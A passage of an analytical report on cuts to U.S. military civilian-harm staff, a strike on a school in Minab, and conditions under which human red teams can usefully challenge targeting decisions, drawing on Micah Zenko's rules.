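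The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported all the commands, had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. Before the cuts, it had been building a map layer for Maven that showed the civilian surroundings of targets, and an AI assistant for the staff who check that information. In one exercise, the assistant cut the time those checks took by 97 percent. The Department of War reports no figure for accuracy, so the exercise is evidence only that the checks were faster.

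Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts for the war. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had been routine but never required.

The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school. If the team had had one 40-hour week to review 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent 24 minutes on each, long enough to compare a recent satellite image with the file. One person would have had 2.4 minutes. But even ten people would have found nothing if nobody had invited them to the planning, so restoring the posts would not be enough.

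### The case for the cuts

The Department of War formally attributes the cuts to a "realignment of priorities and resources". Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told the inspector general that the centre and the related policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. He rejected the recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law, arguing that the department already complied because it had appointed the senior official the law requires and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed because the law also requires that official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it.

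The inspector general's findings are a better argument for cuts than the one the Pentagon made. After nearly three years, the department had not fully completed any of the plan's 11 objectives. The steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. By February 2025, only five of the ten combatant commands had draft policies, and most had not recently carried out strikes. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the department was building an expensive bureaucracy in places that rarely needed one.

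The programme's defenders also had no measured results to cite. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended setting performance goals to assess whether the plan was working, but the department refused. Without such goals, nobody could prove that the programme had prevented mistakes or that it had wasted money.

These points make a stronger case for reforming the programme than for nearly abolishing it. If most commands rarely strike anything, the obvious saving is to move their red team posts to commands that strike more often, such as Central Command. Before Minab, commands and the Joint Staff had also warned that the cuts would make failed strikes and civilian deaths more likely. Hegseth had not announced a formal decision by April 2026, although most of the cuts had already happened.

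### Testing the conditions for a useful challenge

The three strikes and the earlier cases suggest six conditions. These can be compared with six rules that the political scientist Micah Zenko drew from interviews with practitioners for his book *Red Team* (2015).

| Condition | Closest of Zenko's rules | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| The commander wants the challenge | The boss must buy in; be willing to hear bad news and act on it | Cases |
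| The challenger is independent but has access | Be outside and objective, but also inside and aware | Cases for access, experiments for independence |
| The challenger can hold a strike or demand a written answer | None | Judgement |
| The challenger is safe from reprisal | None | Mostly judgement |
| The force logs and scores objections | None | Judgement |
| Funding is stable | None | One programme's history |

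Zenko's rules also come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, so agreement with them is only modest support. He wrote about companies and government agencies as well as armed forces, which may explain why none of his rules gives the red team power to stop anything.

Two cases suggest that a commander's willingness to listen matters more than the challenger's formal powers. In Mogadishu in 1993, a brigade commander changed an order to fire after a lawyer he trusted said two words, although the lawyer had no power to hold the strike and nobody had to answer him in writing. Israel's devil's advocate had direct access to leaders in 2023 but changed nothing important. The reasoning becomes circular, however, if a commander is called willing only because he listened. To avoid this, a force could check beforehand, for example, whether a commander asks for the objection before giving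 an opinion, or has ever delayed a strike because of one.

**Independence with access.** The three strikes support access most strongly. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target couldn't reach the right person in time, the Uruzgan screeners had to go through the drone crew, and the Minab analyst's note was in a separate tool. None of these people was a designated challenger; they were doing ordinary jobs and happened to know something relevant. A force might therefore gain more from collecting the doubts its staff already have than from appointing someone to invent new ones. A designated challenger could also collect these doubts by searching every system, connected or not, for remarks about a target and taking them to the approver. The case for independence comes mainly from research on shared errors and authentic dissent.

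No challenger in these cases could hold a strike or require a written answer, so nobody can say from experience how often either power would have worked. In Minab, a rule could have required the approver of any strike based on an expired record to write down the date of the newest image and what it showed, so someone would have had to look at the image. A rule that required only a reason would have been much weaker, because an officer could paste "expediency" into hundreds of files.

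Written answers carry a legal risk for commanders. A logged warning can later prove that they knew of a danger, which is central to a finding of recklessness. That risk may make them take warnings seriously, but it may also make them keep doubts off the record. A force would probably have to log warnings automatically, so that leaving a warning out takes more effort than answering it.

**Protection from reprisal.** Tenet praised the officer who questioned the Belgrade target, while Kruse was dismissed, but neither case shows how many other people spoke up or kept quiet as a result. Protection alone is not enough. Israeli analysts could write dissenting memos without punishment, according to the former head of their division, but few did. The independent appraisals proposed earlier would help, but a challenger could still be wrong often enough to deserve removal. A log would help to distinguish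 such a removal from retaliation.

A log of whether a challenger's past objections proved right could help a commander judge a new one, once it covers enough cases. If 3 of the last 20 objections proved right and the cases are similar, the next one suggests roughly a 15 percent chance of a mistake. That is ample reason to check a school-sized building that can wait until tomorrow, but it may not be for a launcher about to fire. The Pentagon was developing a platform to store data on civilian harm after strikes, but testers found it unusable and the Army then suspended the work. A force that wants to score its challengers also needs to record the objections that commanders accepted, and to find out afterwards what the target really was.

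Stable funding gives challengers time to earn trust, but it doesn't make their challenges effective. A red team can lose its school, staff and instructors within a few months, as the American programme did. Israel's office survived for half a century and still failed to change its leaders' minds. Congress could protect the posts by writing them into law, as it did for the Center of Excellence, although the centre lost more than three quarters of its staff while keeping its legal mandate.

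Three of Zenko's rules have no match among the six conditions. He wants red teamers to be "fearless skeptics with finesse", and the complaints about Israel's confrontational challengers suggest he is right about the finesse. He also recommends varying the techniques, because people learn to anticipate a red team that repeats itself. A fixed list of questions has this weakness, though a cell with two minutes has little time for variety. His last rule is to red team just enough, because constant challenge wears an organisation down. In targeting, that would mean saving holds for cases like the school in Minab, where the evidence is old, the building may be full of people and nothing is lost by looking again.
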